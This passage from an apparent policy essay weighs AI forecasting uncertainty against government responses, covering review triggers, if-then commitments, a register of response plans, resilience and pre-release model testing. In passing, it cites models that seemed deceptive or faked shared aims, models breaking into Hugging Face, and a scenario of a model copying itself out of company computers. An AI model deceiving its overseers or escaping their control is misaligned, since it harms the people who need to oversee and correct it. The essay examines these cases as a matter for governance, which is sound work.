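The advice on innovation favors some objectives over others. It suits a government that wants American leadership in AI, which is one of the aims in the RAND report. If the main danger is that AI develops faster than people can control it, paying for more computing infrastructure could make early arrival both more likely and more dangerous. Robust decision making requires people to state their objectives at the start, and a policy that is robust for one objective may be risky for another.

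Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the labour advice. If AI quickly takes over a broad range of office work, comparable new jobs may not appear in time for retraining to help. To prepare for this, a government would need to expand its current programmes and have a way to support people's incomes for a long period.

### Indicators and review triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest five areas to watch, each of which bears on a question that divides forecasters.

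| Area | What to watch | Status in early 2026 | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of reasoning | Tests that resist memorisation | Expert level on some tests, well below it on others | Can current methods produce general reasoning? |
| AI research | Share of tasks automated, and AI's part in new ideas | Large reported gains in programming, with people still setting the direction | Will AI speed up its own development? |
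| Economic value | Productivity and depth of adoption | Gains for some workers, nothing visible in national statistics | How quickly do new abilities change the economy? |
| Computing investment | Cost of training runs, and whether bigger ones still help | $100 million to $1 billion a run | Will larger training runs keep improving AI? |
| Sensitive capabilities | National security tests, such as hacking and biology | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | When does knowledge become practical ability? |

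Part of the status column was out of date within a few months. It listed FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below experts, but AI had nearly mastered it by September. The column's description of AI as having "limited ability" to carry out operations alone also looks doubtful now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face.

The RAND report suggests that plans assuming late arrival be revised if AI automates half of AI research or if it completes, without human help, software projects that take people several weeks.

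The software trigger shows how hard it is to define a threshold. METR estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Applying Redwood Research's rough factor of 20 for easily checked software tasks would raise that to about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. For ordinary work inside AI companies, the figure would be only about two hours. The same model has arguably reached the trigger on some tasks but is far from it on others. A usable trigger would state the type of project, the success rate and who runs the test.

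### Automatic responses or continuing review

Sarma and colleagues want these triggers to prompt a review and doubt that governments should commit to specific responses. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

Sarma and colleagues also argue against automatic responses on the grounds that past milestones changed policy very little, but perhaps that was because nobody had committed to changing it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that people act now on the commitments they would have made a few years ago. Its example is a 2020 rule that would have paused AI development once models seemed deceptive or pretended to share people's aims, and it argues that models have now done or nearly done these things. But the example also supports RAND's case, because the rule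 would have imposed an expensive pause in response to behaviour whose importance experts still dispute.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents if-then commitments as a way to prepare for rapid progress without slowing it unnecessarily. Developers' risk tiers are an example, and Karnofsky (2024) adds that a developer without the required safeguards would delay deployment if necessary. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause shows that such commitments are weak when the company can rewrite them once they become inconvenient.

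Commitments can also help people cooperate. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments based on climate change in which groups have to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players don't know where the threshold for disaster lies, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate, because each player doubts that the others will pay. Mengesha thinks AI companies and governments are in a similar position, because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and can't see how the others would respond.

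He proposes a public register of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. For each scenario, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would register what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register could then find gaps and conflicts in the plans and organise drills. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised. The detailed plans could stay confidential.

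Mengesha recognises the cost of setting triggers badly. False alarms damage their credibility and create pressure to relax them, while missed alarms let harm build up. Whether a response should be automatic depends on how these costs compare with the cost of delay. Let q be the probability that the danger is real when the trigger fires, d the number of months officials would otherwise take to decide, h the harm avoided by responding a month sooner and K the cost of responding to a false alarm. An automatic response is better when

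q × h × d > (1 − q) × K.

Suppose q is 30%, officials would take three months to decide, and each month of delay does 10 units of harm if the danger is real. The left side is then 0.3 × 3 × 10 = 9. If tighter security does 2 units of harm in a false alarm, the right side is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so the measure should be automatic. If a halt to development does 20 units of harm in a false alarm, the right side is 14, so officials should review the evidence first. This assumes that officials will eventually make the right decision. If lobbying or competition would probably stop them from acting at all, the case for an automatic response is stronger.

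The disagreement is narrower than it appears because a trigger could automatically require a company to notify the government, tighten security and open its records to investigators, while elected officials still decided whether to order a halt. The rule should also set a deadline for the review and specify what happens if nobody decides by then, since a review without a deadline can drag on with no action taken.

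### Resilience, and whether there is time for it

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks, meaning the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures based on the idea that superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies.

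The Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposes four kinds of policy. Governments would protect democratic institutions and civil society, build the technical and political abilities that defences depend on, and choose measures that help however AI develops. They would also adopt some measures that assume AI remains under human control, which are less robust than the rest because they depend on one kind of future.

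Mengesha gives another reason to invest in resilience that doesn't depend on AI being normal. Most safety policies aim at prevention, but even very reliable prevention sometimes fails. If safeguards stop 99% of serious attacks and there are 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. He still thinks prevention matters most for risks to human survival, since nobody can recover from extinction.

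People can also agree on these policies while rejecting the theory behind them. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual early effects are no reason to expect AI to keep behaving like past technologies. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because letting defences fall behind attacks becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more powerful. Robust decision making is meant to find plans like these, which people can support for different reasons.

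A bigger problem is that many slow preparations will be useless if advanced AI arrives in two or three years. Sarma and colleagues concede this about much of their own agenda. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, by contrast, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and concludes that preparations for catastrophic risks are on track.

In the invented example, if AI arrives before the new capacity is ready, the government loses the full 100 plus the 5 it spent. Let r be the chance that the capacity is ready in time, given that AI comes early. Building capacity then beats waiting when p × r is above 5/65, and beats strict limits when p × (2 − r) is below 45/65. If r is 100%, building capacity is the best choice when p is between 8% and 69%, as before. If r is 50%, that range shrinks to between 15% and 46%. Once r falls to 20%, the range disappears, and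 the government should either wait or impose limits, whatever the value of p.

Minimax regret gives an even harsher result. If the government treats AI arriving before the capacity is ready as a separate future, building capacity has a regret of 85 in that future, so the rule favours strict limits however unlikely that future is. This is a good reason not to use the rule alone when one remote possibility can decide the result.

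A government can raise r by starting with the preparations that take the least time. Within months, it can borrow staff from existing testing organisations, agree on emergency contacts with AI companies and draft emergency rules, while it trains its own specialists over several years. A temporary limit on development could also give slower preparations time to finish, so combining policies may work better than choosing one.

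### What governments can monitor now

Monitoring is useful under almost any forecast, and governments can begin much of it quickly. At a January 2026 meeting, members of Congress and security experts discussed warning signs of more general and autonomous AI, along with "no-regrets" steps the US government could take (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and expand their response as conditions change. Both require officials who can interpret technical evidence.

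Sarma and colleagues suggest that monitoring on short timelines should resemble quantitative finance, where analysts combine many imperfect, frequently updated signals. A government could track spending on computing power, hiring, adoption by businesses and results on private tests. It could pay independent testers to write new questions every month and keep them secret so that companies can't train models on them. Companies could report their figures on research automation in a standard format that protects commercial secrets.

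The most direct way to monitor new models is to test them before release. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

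Thirty days may be enough to test for known dangers and fix a simple flaw. But if testers find a danger that requires a safeguard with a three-year lead time, the government can only restrict the model or accept the risk. Access just before release also comes too late for the government to learn how much a company has been using the model for its own research. For that, the government would need access, or at least a report, when a company first uses a model internally.

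The June withdrawal shows that the US government can act within days without a trigger agreed in advance. This gives officials the flexibility that Sarma and colleagues value, but companies and other governments do not know what would prompt the next intervention. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. The administration could publish the kinds of danger it tests for, and who decides how to respond, without revealing the tests themselves.
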